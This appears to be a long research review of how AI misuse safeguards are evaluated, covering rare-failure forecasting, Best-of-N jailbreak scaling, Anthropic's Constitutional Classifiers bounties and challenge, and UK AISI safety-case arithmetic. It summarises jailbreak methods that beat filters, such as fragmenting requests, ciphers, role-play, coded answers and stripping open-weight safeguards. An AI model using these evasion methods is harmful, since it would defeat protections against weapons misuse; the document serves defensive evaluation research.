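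Most of these forecasts predicted the probability of one fixed sentence, which a computer can calculate in a single pass, but a real attacker would accept any wording that worked. A smaller test sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, offer a cheaper way to estimate the probability of any harmful answer. They alter the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version of it, sample answers from that version, and correct for the change. If *P*(*x*) is the original model's probability of writing answer *x*, *Q*(*x*) is the unsafe version's, and *h*(*x*) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from *k* answers is

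(1/*k*) × Σ [*P*(*xᵢ*) / *Q*(*xᵢ*)] × *h*(*xᵢ*)

If half of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to write each of them, the original's estimated rate of harmful answers is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. This technique, called importance sampling, matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a closed product.

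The same work shows how many failures a test can miss when it samples only one answer per prompt. Llama-3.1-8B, an open Meta model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of StrongREJECT's 313 plain requests when asked once. When Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one answer that the automated judge labeled harmful. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Some of these may be false alarms, since the judge has more chances to make a mistake when it grades so many answers.

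Other work from 2026 tries to find rare answers without using an unsafe copy of the model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and repeatedly shift their sampling budget toward partial answers that seem likely to become harmful. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) targets probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. It splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones, much as a one-in-a-million event could consist of six steps that each happen one time in ten. Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, provide a general framework, but Angell and colleagues report that their experiments measured the readability of stories, not safety. All these methods estimate a small probability with less computation, but someone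 still has to choose the prompts.

### Forecasting from more attempts

A second group of forecasts keeps the harmful requests fixed and predicts how the success rate changes as an attacker tries each one more times. Earlier work on Best-of-N jailbreaking found that, for most models, the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls roughly as a power law, *ak*⁻ᵇ, where *k* is the number of attempts. When most requests have succeeded, this quantity is close to the share that have not.

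This was puzzling because, for any single request, the chance that all *k* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, where *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and this falls exponentially, much faster than a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference by the mix of requests. The easy ones succeed early, and after that the average depends on the requests with tiny success probabilities. The paper proves that a power law with exponent *b* appears only if the number of requests with success probability near *p* grows like *p*ᵇ⁻¹ as *p* approaches zero. Llama 3 8B was an exception that supports this explanation. Attackers broke it on every request within their budget, so no group of very hard requests slowed the average down, and its success rate rose faster than a power law.

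It follows that testers can estimate the spread of success probabilities and calculate the curve from it. On artificial data, this took Schaeffer and colleagues between a hundredth and a ten-thousandth of the computing that fitting the curve directly did. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn the idea into a forecast. They assume that the success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. If ASR(*n*) is the success rate with *n* attempts per request, the prediction for a larger number *N* is

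ASR(*N*) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(*n*)) × (*n*/*N*)^α

Suppose 60% of requests have succeeded after 100 attempts. With α = 0.3, the formula predicts 80% after 1,000 attempts, and with α = 0.6 it predicts 90%. The success rate therefore grows faster when α is larger, although Feng and colleagues write the opposite in one passage.

They tested three attacks on two models with two judges, using HarmBench requests. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points (1.25 in their introduction). A naive forecast was off by 12.04 points because it gives a request that failed 100 times no chance of ever succeeding. They also found that the attack with the higher success rate on the first attempt can have the lower one by the fifteenth, so a ranking based on single attempts may not hold for an attacker who keeps trying.

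These are good forecasts, but only over a tenfold increase, and they help little when no attempt has succeeded, because the data then can't determine α and the best fit is a success rate that stays at zero. The beta distribution also implies that every request will succeed eventually, so the formula can't describe a filter that blocks some requests every time. The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so it will underestimate the success of an attacker who learns from each refusal and overestimate that of one whose account the company closes after twenty attempts.

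### Rare kinds of prompt

The most serious evidence against these forecasts comes from real conversations. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the straight-line method of Jones and colleagues to toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They predicted how likely the riskiest prompt was to make the model start its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one of the worse cases, it was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low, even though it extrapolated only from 250 prompts to 2,050.

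Schwarzer and Niekum separate the forecast's error into three parts. The first is noise from having few top scores, which usually makes the forecast too high. The second arises because the line may bend in either direction beyond the test data. The third arises when deployment includes a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks, and it always makes the forecast too low. Jones and colleagues may have tended to overestimate because this third error was small in their data. One model had written all their queries for a given substance from the same instruction, so there were probably few rare kinds to miss.

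Extrapolation avoids the zero-failure bound for prompts like those in the test, but not for kinds of prompt the test missed. A kind that makes up 0.1% of traffic is absent from a random sample of 520 prompts 59% of the time. When it is absent, a line fitted to the other prompts' scores can't show how dangerous it is, unless the missing kind happens to behave like the others.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its failures follow the line. A method meant to change the model as little as possible reduced the squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2. They warn that training a model against a risk score may lower the score without making the model safer, for example if the model just fails later in its answer, so testers should check it with measures not used in training.

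Even small changes in wording can affect how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had a model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4, a Microsoft model, rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. They checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples, which is too few to confirm the lower figure. They also report accurate forecasts for "unseen" requests, but they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every unseen request was a variant of one in the test set. This made the task easier than predicting a new kind of request.

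### Trials that are not independent

Many prompts in a test set resemble each other because writers often produce them from a few templates, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the rest. Survey statisticians correct for this kind of similarity by dividing the sample size *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average number of prompts in a group of similar ones and ρ is the correlation between results within a group.

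With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, Kaur finds a divisor of 1.9, so 520 prompts provide about as much evidence as 274 independent ones. With groups of 25, they provide about as much as 153. The earlier ratio of 0.073, for failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, rises to about 0.25 with groups of ten and 0.46 with groups of 25. A clean result then cuts the odds of the higher failure rate about fourfold or twofold, instead of fourteenfold. This correction is rough, and the audit doesn't measure the correlation for any of the suites, but it does show that modest similarity among prompts can remove most of the evidence from a clean result.

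Sampling several answers to each prompt also creates groups. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which describes 328 prompts with five answers each and counts four prompts that drew a response worse than a refusal. A reader can calculate that between 0.33% and 3.09% of such prompts draw a response that bad, but can't calculate the share of harmful answers because the report doesn't give their number among the 1,640.

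A test with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate for prompts like those in the test. If real prompts differ, the failure rate on them could be anything, however large the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chats and found the benchmark prompts about three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. A test made up of attacks should differ from these queries, since most people who use a chatbot aren't attacking it. A fair comparison would need a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of no public one.

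Even that collection would represent only past attackers. An attacker who adapts to the system chooses prompts because they work, so testers have no fixed mix of prompts to sample. A claim about such an attacker needs evidence from whole campaigns, with *q₁* measured on a weak system.

For the simpler claims, developers mostly need to publish numbers they already have. Kaur looked at nine public documents on leading models and found only one result that gave the exact number of both failures and trials.

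## Constitutional Classifiers under paid and public attack

Constitutional Classifiers are filters meant to keep Anthropic's Claude models from helping anyone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic has paid outsiders to attack several versions and has published figures on hours, attempts and breaks, which readers can use to estimate how much work a break takes.

### Filters trained on written rules

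The "constitution" is a plain-language list of content the filters should block and content they should allow. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic turns this list into filters. A model with no safety training writes requests and answers for every category. Other programs translate these, paraphrase them and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic then trains a language model on the labeled results until it can tell harmful text from harmless text. Listing harmless content reduces wrong refusals, such as refusals of high-school chemistry questions.

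An input classifier checks each request before Claude answers. As Claude writes, an output classifier estimates after each token (a word or part of one) how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and it cuts the answer off once the estimate crosses a threshold. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also cuts off more harmless answers, such as those to chemistry students.

### Why one answered question is not a break

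Anthropic's threat model is a person with basic scientific training who wants to build such a weapon but can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one. The company expects the work to take weeks or months and require dozens of questions. It therefore gives attackers a fixed list of eight or ten questions and asks for a universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to all of them.

To grade an attacker's answer, Anthropic collects answers to the same question from a model without safeguards and lists the details that recur. A language model counts how many of these details the attacker's answer contains. The answer passes if it scores at least half the average for the model without safeguards.

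Sharma and colleagues illustrate the reasoning with a project whose steps must all succeed. They assume a 95% chance of completing a step with fully detailed help and a 50% chance with half the detail. Based on their most successful attacker, they assume that the guarded model gives full detail 60% of the time and half the detail otherwise. The chance per step is then

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

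Over 50 steps, the chance of finishing falls from 0.95⁵⁰, about 8%, to 0.77⁵⁰, about two in a million. Sharma and colleagues concede that real steps depend on each other and that a person who fails can ask again, so the exact figures are unreliable. But the example shows why many slightly worse answers could matter more than one refusal.

Grading for detail also accounts for how much a disguise degrades an answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4 answer difficult science questions under two jailbreaks that disguised both the request and the answer. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% under one and to 49% under the other.

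### The private bounty

A bug bounty is an offer to pay outsiders for flaws they report. When Anthropic announced this one in August 2024, no technology company had a formal program to pay for safety flaws in chatbot output, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Anthropic ran it through HackerOne, a company that manages bounties, and invited 405 of 800 applicants. Of those invited, 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 requests and triggered the filters at least three times.

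The attackers had about two months to work on ten questions and could earn up to $15,000 per report. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that the attackers worked 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate was calibrated with self-reported hours, so it may be too high.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak. Nine reports contained answers to more than six questions at the half-detail standard. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report had answers to more than five. Anthropic paid $95,000, mostly for partial successes. The participants with the highest-scoring reports mainly exploited the grader. They reworded questions to be about something harmless but related, or asked for very long answers, and so earned points for details that happened to be on the list.

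One report did seem to contain a universal jailbreak. An error in the surrounding software had let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues didn't count it because the classifier itself had worked, which is reasonable in a study of classifiers. But an attacker can exploit a failure in any component, so the count for the whole system is arguably one.

This prototype was also unusable because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A filter that refuses that much traffic should be hard to bypass.

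### From the prototype to a usable filter

Sharma and colleagues then built an improved version. They greatly expanded the list of harmless content, reset the thresholds, used more ways of rewriting the training examples, and based the classifiers on Claude 3.5 Haiku instead of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When it covered the same subject matter as the prototype, the new version refused about 1.74% of traffic.

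The published version had a different constitution that covered only chemical weapons. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, but the increase was not statistically significant. It also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

Anthropic tested this version with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's post accompanying the paper, 86% of the prompts succeeded against Claude alone and 4.4% succeeded against Claude with the filters. This was a static test, and Sharma and colleagues had chosen the thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in their own jailbreak dataset.

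People spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, but the low refusal rate came from its successor, which they had not attacked. The two results therefore don't show that a single filter both withstood that much attack and rarely refused users. Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers built on larger models caught more attacks, and the successor used a smaller model than the prototype, which is a reason for caution. More training data may have made up for this, but only a new round of attacks could show whether it did.

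### The public challenge

Anthropic ran a public demonstration from February 3 to 10, 2025, with eight levels to clear in order, each a question about chemical weapons. Nobody cleared all eight in the first five days, but four participants, one of them a team of two, did so in the last two days. Anthropic judged one participant's method universal and another's borderline, because the second participant had to feed in parts of one answer. The other two used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Successful methods included ciphers, role-play and replacing sensitive words with innocent ones.

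Anthropic offered no prize at first. On the third day, it offered $10,000 to the first person to clear every level and $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak, and it eventually paid the four winners $55,000 in total. Anthropic counted 339 participants, who had more than 300,000 conversations over about 3,700 hours. All 339 passed the first question, so the count apparently leaves out people who never cleared a level. One participant met the criterion for a universal jailbreak, but a test with only the first question would have counted 339 successful attackers.

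Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) adds that each winner needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. The report also compares the answers that passed with those of an unguarded model. Across all eight questions, the jailbreaks earned about 69% of the unguarded model's points. On the second question they scored higher, 4.8 to 4.4, although Anthropic writes that the unguarded model scored consistently much higher. Most of the jailbreaks' scores were barely above the pass mark, as expected when participants moved on to the next level as soon as they passed.

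Some conditions made the attackers' work easier than a real attacker's. They learned right away from the automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, so a method that worked once kept working. The grader also made mistakes, refusing to grade about 1% of submissions, and Anthropic found that 0.26% would have had a different outcome on a second run.

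In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it deployed with these filters as part of its stricter "AI Safety Level 3" protections. Anthropic warned that the challenge results might not apply to Opus 4, because the deployed classifiers were smaller and were meant to wrongly refuse fewer requests.

### The second generation

By January 2026, Anthropic's further testing had found two weaknesses in the old design. Attackers could get past the input classifier by splitting a request into harmless-looking fragments and having Claude reassemble them. They could also have Claude answer in a code that the output classifier couldn't interpret without seeing the request.

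Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two filters with an "exchange classifier" that checks the answer together with the request. It used 50% more compute than the two filters, so they added a first classifier that uses less compute and passes on only suspicious conversations. In the final system, this first classifier is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that Claude already computes while it writes. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

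The bounties for these systems paid up to $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign. Cunningham and colleagues count a "high-risk vulnerability" when one attack answers more than five of the eight questions at the half-detail standard:

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that answered all eight | Traffic refused | Computing cost relative to the old pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
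| Old pair of filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and the one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. Cunningham and colleagues call this system the most robust of the four because it had the fewest vulnerabilities per attempt. A single vulnerability is too little evidence for this ranking. If the final system were as weak as the two-stage system, attackers would find at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts about 48% of the time. Even at the old pair's rate, they would find at most one about 12% of the time.

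Together, the three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old pair. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 22, so checking requests and answers together probably helps. But some of the questions, the rewards and the Claude models behind the filters also changed between campaigns, so even this comparison is uncertain.

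The reductions in added computing and refusals are much better established. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that added computing fell from 23.7% to roughly 1% and that refusals fell by 87%, from the 0.38% published in 2025 to 0.05%. Compared with the old pair in the table, refusals fell by about a third, and the two intermediate systems refused even less.

A refusal rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about chemistry. Sharma and colleagues found that wrong refusals by the first-generation classifiers rose more noticeably on chemistry questions. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. The remaining wrong refusals therefore mainly affect scientists and students whose work resembles what the filters block. A separate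 refusal rate for this group would show how large the problem is.

### Breaks per hour of attack

The published hours allow a rough estimate of how long a break takes. Suppose attackers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of λ per hour of work. The chance that they find none in *H* hours is e^(−λ*H*). Setting this to 5%, as in the zero-failure bound, gives

λ ≤ 3/*H*

The private bounty had no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours, so the rate could be as high as one per 1,580 hours. With one success, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7:

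| Test | Hours | Universal jailbreaks | Observed rate | Highest plausible rate (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private bounty | 4,720 | 0 | none | one per 1,580 hours |
| Public challenge | 3,700 | 1 | one per 3,700 hours | one per 780 hours |
| Second generation, final system | 1,736 | 0 | none | one per 580 hours |

The final system has the weakest guarantee of the three because attackers spent the least time on it. If its true rate of universal jailbreaks were the one observed in the public challenge, a 1,736-hour campaign would still produce none 63% of the time. At that rate, the private bounty would have produced none 28% of the time. Neither result is good evidence that the system tested was harder to break than the one broken in February 2025.

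### What the hours leave out

The calculation treats everyone's hours as equal. Participants in the public challenge worked about 11 hours each on average, while the winners needed at least 33. A total of 3,700 hours could mean 74 people working 50 hours each or 3,700 people working one hour each. The constant-rate formula gives both groups the same chance of finding a break, but if a break takes a skilled person 33 hours, the second group would never find one. The success rate among people who spent at least 33 hours on the problem would be more useful.

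People who stop early cause a similar error. When the challenge ended, two participants had passed the seventh question but not the eighth, which had taken the winners at least three hours. With another day, there might have been six winners instead of four.

Weak incentives can also make a system look strong. Anthropic calculated that its later top reward of $26,000 would pay a skilled attacker $520 an hour for a jailbreak that took 50 hours. But most attackers don't succeed, and the private bounty paid out about $20 per hour of work and the public challenge about $15. A security professional might well have preferred other paid work. Some people took part for fun or reputation, which the payouts don't reflect.

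Once a method is public, others can copy it, and the average becomes almost useless. Anthropic considers published universal jailbreaks the most important threat, since they would let a novice benefit from an expert's work. Besides using the filters, it therefore monitors conversations after the fact and pays firms to watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks. It says that it can often fix a vulnerability within one to ten days.

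These measures matter for the safety margin because the filters alone would not have stopped an attacker as skilled as the winners. Anthropic assumes that an attacker has weeks or months, and 50 hours is little more than a week of full-time work. Whether the whole service would have stopped such an attacker depends on how quickly Anthropic would have noticed and responded, which the challenge didn't test.

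Bounties can also miss attacks that need better tools. Participants found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts on the two-stage system, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that its automated method had produced universal jailbreaks against both Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input filter for GPT-5. Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met its bounty's standard and developed countermeasures. UK AISI notes that the method took months of research, whereas Anthropic designed the classifiers to resist less skilled attackers with smaller budgets. That is a fair defense of the filters for that threat model, but a bounty that finds no universal jailbreak is evidence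 only about attackers roughly as skilled as its participants.

### What the universal criterion misses

When Anthropic published the first results, Willison (2025) was disappointed that it had asked only for a universal jailbreak, because a method that worked on some of the questions would also have revealed a concerning gap. The public challenge supports his criticism. The two winners who used several separate jailbreaks got detailed answers to all eight questions, and someone who wanted those answers wouldn't mind needing more than one method. If getting all eight answers counts as a failure, regardless of the number of jailbreaks used, the system failed four times, or once per 925 hours.

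Anthropic acknowledges that its protection is weaker against attackers who need only a little help or who take a route to a weapon that the company hasn't focused on. It considers these threats less likely. Another weakness is that the grading standard compares each answer with what the unguarded model would have written. As models improve, half the detail in the unguarded model's answer may come to include everything an attacker needs, so a system could keep passing while the answers it fails to block become more dangerous.

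The ongoing bounty has a narrow scope. As of March 2026, Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offered up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets the model to answer a set of harmful biological questions. Participants get free access to the filters on the newest model, but they must sign a non-disclosure agreement and can't publish a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic fixes it. These restrictions help keep working attacks away from novices, but they also leave outsiders dependent on Anthropic for the results.

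Willison (2026) noted in June that Anthropic still claimed nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Claude Mythos, one of its newer models. The company described a jailbreak that had prompted a US government response as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Both descriptions may be accurate, but the government evidently thought a narrow jailbreak was serious enough to act on. Sharma and colleagues had published how many of the ten questions each report answered, at both levels of detail. Readers with a different threat model can use those figures to set their own threshold, which they can't do when a company reports only that nobody found a universal jailbreak.

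## The UK AI Security Institute's method: from attacker effort to a safety case

The winners of Anthropic's public challenge needed 50 hours on average to get past its filters. Whether 50 hours is enough depends on how long real attackers will keep trying and how much damage they could do. The UK AI Security Institute has proposed a way to combine these factors. It published general principles in February 2025. In May, it worked with outside researchers to publish a detailed example that converts red-teamers' effort into expected harm.

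### One requirement in five steps

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends five steps for developers who want to show that their safeguards work. Suppose a company is about to release a coding assistant and worries that it could be used to write ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

1. **State the requirement.** The company turns its usage policy, which forbids cyberattacks, into something the safeguards must achieve against a named attacker: "The safeguards must stop a lone amateur with less than $30,000 from using the assistant to shut down a hospital's computers." Professional gangs fall outside this requirement, so the later evidence won't cover them.
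2. **Set out the safeguards.** The company lists its refusal training and filters, which limit what a user can get from the system. It adds identity checks and bans, which keep attackers out altogether, and a bounty for new jailbreaks, which helps to keep the other safeguards working. The institute leaves theft of the model out of scope, although a thief would escape all of these.
3. **Document the evidence.** The company pays red-teamers to attack the whole service for two months, runs a static test as a quick check, and has an outside firm review both.
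4. **Plan the reassessment.** New jailbreaks will appear after release, so the company schedules a new test every month and another whenever someone publishes a jailbreak that works.
5. **Decide whether all this suffices.** The company writes a justification, shows it to outside critics and publishes a redacted version.

The five steps give the company a good outline for an argument, but it gets stuck on the last one. If its red-teamers needed 60 hours to get useful help, it has no number to compare that with, so it can't tell whether 60 hours is a lot.

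### Timing the red team

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) supply that number for a hypothetical developer. The team came from the institute, the research group Redwood Research and elsewhere. The developer wants to show that its safeguarded assistant adds no more than a fixed amount of expected harm per year. The attacker is a novice with less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

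Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests that represents the attacker's whole project, and they keep it secret from the people who build the safeguards. Red-teamers then try to get the model to answer the requests, in any order and any wording. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model would give without safeguards). Each red-teamer's results form a curve of requests answered against time spent evading the safeguards.

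Account bans would spoil this measurement, because testers who kept losing their accounts would have little time left to look for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer therefore bans nobody, but tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds a time penalty. A separate team works out the penalty by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks, and experts adjust it for illegal methods that testers can't use.

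Clymer and colleagues make a similar correction for patching. Their developer retrains its filters every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. A red-teamer with a new jailbreak could get the whole list of requests answered before the next update, while a real novice could use only a few answers a day. The developer therefore also updates the filters after every third answered request during the test.

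Several other choices make the testers' work easier than a real attacker's. They can submit answers as often as once every five minutes without penalty, and they learn their scores immediately, as in Anthropic's public challenge. These conditions should make the test underestimate the effort a novice needs, which is safer than overestimating it.

### From effort to expected damage

Expected damage per year is the number of attempts, *a*, times the damage from a successful one, *D*, times the average chance of success. If *f*(*t*) is the share of attackers who give up after time *t*, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after that much work, then

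*R* = *a* × *D* × Σ *f*(*t*) *p*(*t*)

(Clymer and colleagues use an integral instead of a sum.) The developer calculates this once for a world without the assistant and once for a world with the guarded assistant. The difference is the "uplift", the damage that the assistant adds:

*U* = *R*(guarded) − *R*(none)

The red team's results enter through *p*. Suppose a novice can use *Q* answers per week, so that *r* answers take *r*/*Q* weeks with an unguarded assistant. If evading the safeguards for *r* answers takes an extra *E*(*r*) weeks, then

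*p*(guarded, *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*(unguarded, *r*/*Q*)

In other words, the safeguards don't change what the attacker eventually learns, but they make the attacker wait longer for it.

To apply this to the ransomware company with invented numbers, let a novice use ten answers per week, and let the red team find that every ten answers cost four extra weeks of evasion. Five weeks with the guarded assistant are then worth one week with an unguarded one. Each week of work adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of success without an assistant, 1 point with an unguarded assistant, and 0.2 points with the guarded one. A hundred people try each year:

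| Attackers per year | Weeks before giving up | Successes without an assistant | Successes with an unguarded assistant | Successes with the guarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 40 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Total: 100 | | 1 | 10 | 2 |

If each success causes $10 million in damage, the expected damage is $10 million a year without an assistant, $100 million with an unguarded assistant and $20 million with the guarded one. The guarded assistant therefore adds $10 million a year. If the company set its threshold at $15 million a year before the test, its margin is $5 million a year.

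The company can also express the margin as effort. If attackers needed three weeks of evasion to get ten answers, each week of work would add 0.25 points to their chance of success. They would then succeed 2.5 times a year, and the uplift would be exactly $15 million. With the safeguards, attackers need four weeks to get ten answers. The threshold requires three, so the safety margin is one week.

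### Measured and judged inputs

The result looks like a measurement, but most of its inputs are opinions:

| Input | Value in the example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion time for ten answers | 4 weeks | Red team and ban test, then extrapolation |
| Answers a novice can use | 10 per week | Experts, using tests of the model's capabilities |
| Success with an unguarded assistant | 1 point per week | Experts, using tests of the model's capabilities |
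| Success without an assistant | 0.1 points per week | Expert judgment |
| Time before attackers give up | 4 to 40 weeks | Expert judgment |
| Attempts per year | 100 | Expert judgment |
| Damage per success | $10 million | Expert judgment |

If the true number of attempts is 200, rather than the 100 an expert guessed, the uplift doubles to $20 million and the same safeguards fail. An error in the estimated damage per success has the same effect. The company could time its red team to the nearest hour and still be wrong about safety because of an error in either estimate.

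### When a new attack appears

After release, a new attack can reduce the cost of evasion at any time. In the example, the margin changes as follows:

| Evasion time for ten answers | Expected damage per year | Uplift | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | $20 million | $10 million | $5 million |
| 3.5 weeks | $22.2 million | $12.2 million | $2.8 million |
| 3 weeks | $25 million | $15 million | 0 |
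| 1 week | $50 million | $40 million | −$25 million |
| None | $100 million | $90 million | −$75 million |

A slightly better attack uses up almost half the margin, and a universal jailbreak that anyone can copy removes all of it. The damage doesn't rise immediately, though, because attackers still need time to use what they get. Clymer and colleagues simulate a deployment in which novices start at random times and a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats every safeguard. With their illustrative settings, three months pass before the yearly risk exceeds the threshold. The developer in their example promises to repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month, which would be soon enough, although they describe the one-month figure as arbitrary.

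The ransomware company would have far less time. Suppose each attempt succeeds or fails when the attacker stops working. An attacker who stops *s* weeks after the jailbreak appears has gained 1 percentage point per week since then instead of 0.2, so their chance of success is 0.8*s* points higher than it would have been. The average chance of success therefore rises from 2% to the permitted 2.5% in 0.5/0.8 weeks, or a little over four days. After four weeks, it is 5.2% and the uplift is $42 million a year, nearly three times the threshold.

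Better filters would hardly help. Even if they had been perfect until the jailbreak appeared, the company would exceed its threshold after about 12 days. Clymer and colleagues require the risk to stay below the threshold for the whole response period even if every safeguard suddenly fails, and with these numbers no filter could meet that requirement with a response time of a month. The company would have to respond within days or release a less capable assistant. It could also try to show that the early weeks of a project contribute little to success, in which case the risk would rise more slowly at first. (Anthropic has said that it can often fix a vulnerability within one to ten days, which would sometimes be too slow here.)

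Response time is measured from when the developer learns about an attack, so the UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* recommends measuring risk continuously during deployment, through a bounty or ongoing testing. In the example safety case, red-teamers keep working after release, follow social media, and may buy jailbreaks on black markets at prices a novice could afford. The simulation assumes that a new jailbreak attracts no additional attackers, which seems optimistic for one that makes the news.

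### Expert hours to a universal jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) includes the institute's own measurements of attacker effort. It says that the institute's testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested. These jailbreaks extracted forbidden information almost as accurately as if the model had no safeguards.

In tests covering biological misuse, the effort an expert needed differed about fortyfold between two leading systems released six months apart. For the earlier system, an expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known vulnerability. For the later one, an expert took more than 7 hours and had to develop a new jailbreak.

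The fortyfold difference is between two systems the institute doesn't name, so it shows what a determined company can achieve, not how fast safeguards in general are improving. Biological misuse is also among the best-defended categories. Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, reported in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that a single model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The ransomware company therefore couldn't use a long jailbreak time for biology as evidence about its malware safeguards. It also couldn't assume that a more capable model would be harder to attack, because the institute found almost no correlation between capability and robustness. The institute attributes differences in robustness mainly to how much effort companies put into their defenses.

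The figure of seven expert hours is also hard to use in the uplift model, because the institute expects that a novice would take far longer to develop a similar attack but doesn't estimate how much longer. If a novice needed ten times as long, the jailbreak would take 70 hours, or nearly two weeks of full-time work.

An attacker only has to find a universal jailbreak once. Suppose each attacker in the ransomware example loses two weeks finding one and then uses the assistant freely. The attackers who give up after 4, 10 and 40 weeks still get 2, 8 and 38 useful weeks. They succeed 8 times a year, compared with 10 times without safeguards, and the uplift is $70 million. The earlier result of 2 successes a year depends on attackers having to spend new effort on every ten answers, which happens only if bans and patches keep forcing them to start over. Testers should therefore record the whole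 curve, not just the hours before the first break.

### When anyone can download the weights

A developer who releases a model's weights gives up most of these safeguards. Users can switch off the filters, there are no accounts to ban, and the developer can't patch copies already downloaded. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the biosecurity researcher Steph Guerra describes a test of several open-weight models comparable in capability to the leading closed ones. Her team found it "pretty trivial and low-cost" to remove the models' safeguards.

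In the uplift model, *E*(*r*) becomes a small one-time effort, so the expected damage is close to the unguarded assistant's $100 million. The developer's response time no longer matters, because the developer can't restrict access to a model that people run on their own hardware. The threat model must include attackers who retrain the model, so their budget includes computing power and training data as well as prompts. A realistic test gives the red team that budget before release. OpenAI took this approach with its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, fine-tuning it for harmful uses and then testing it.

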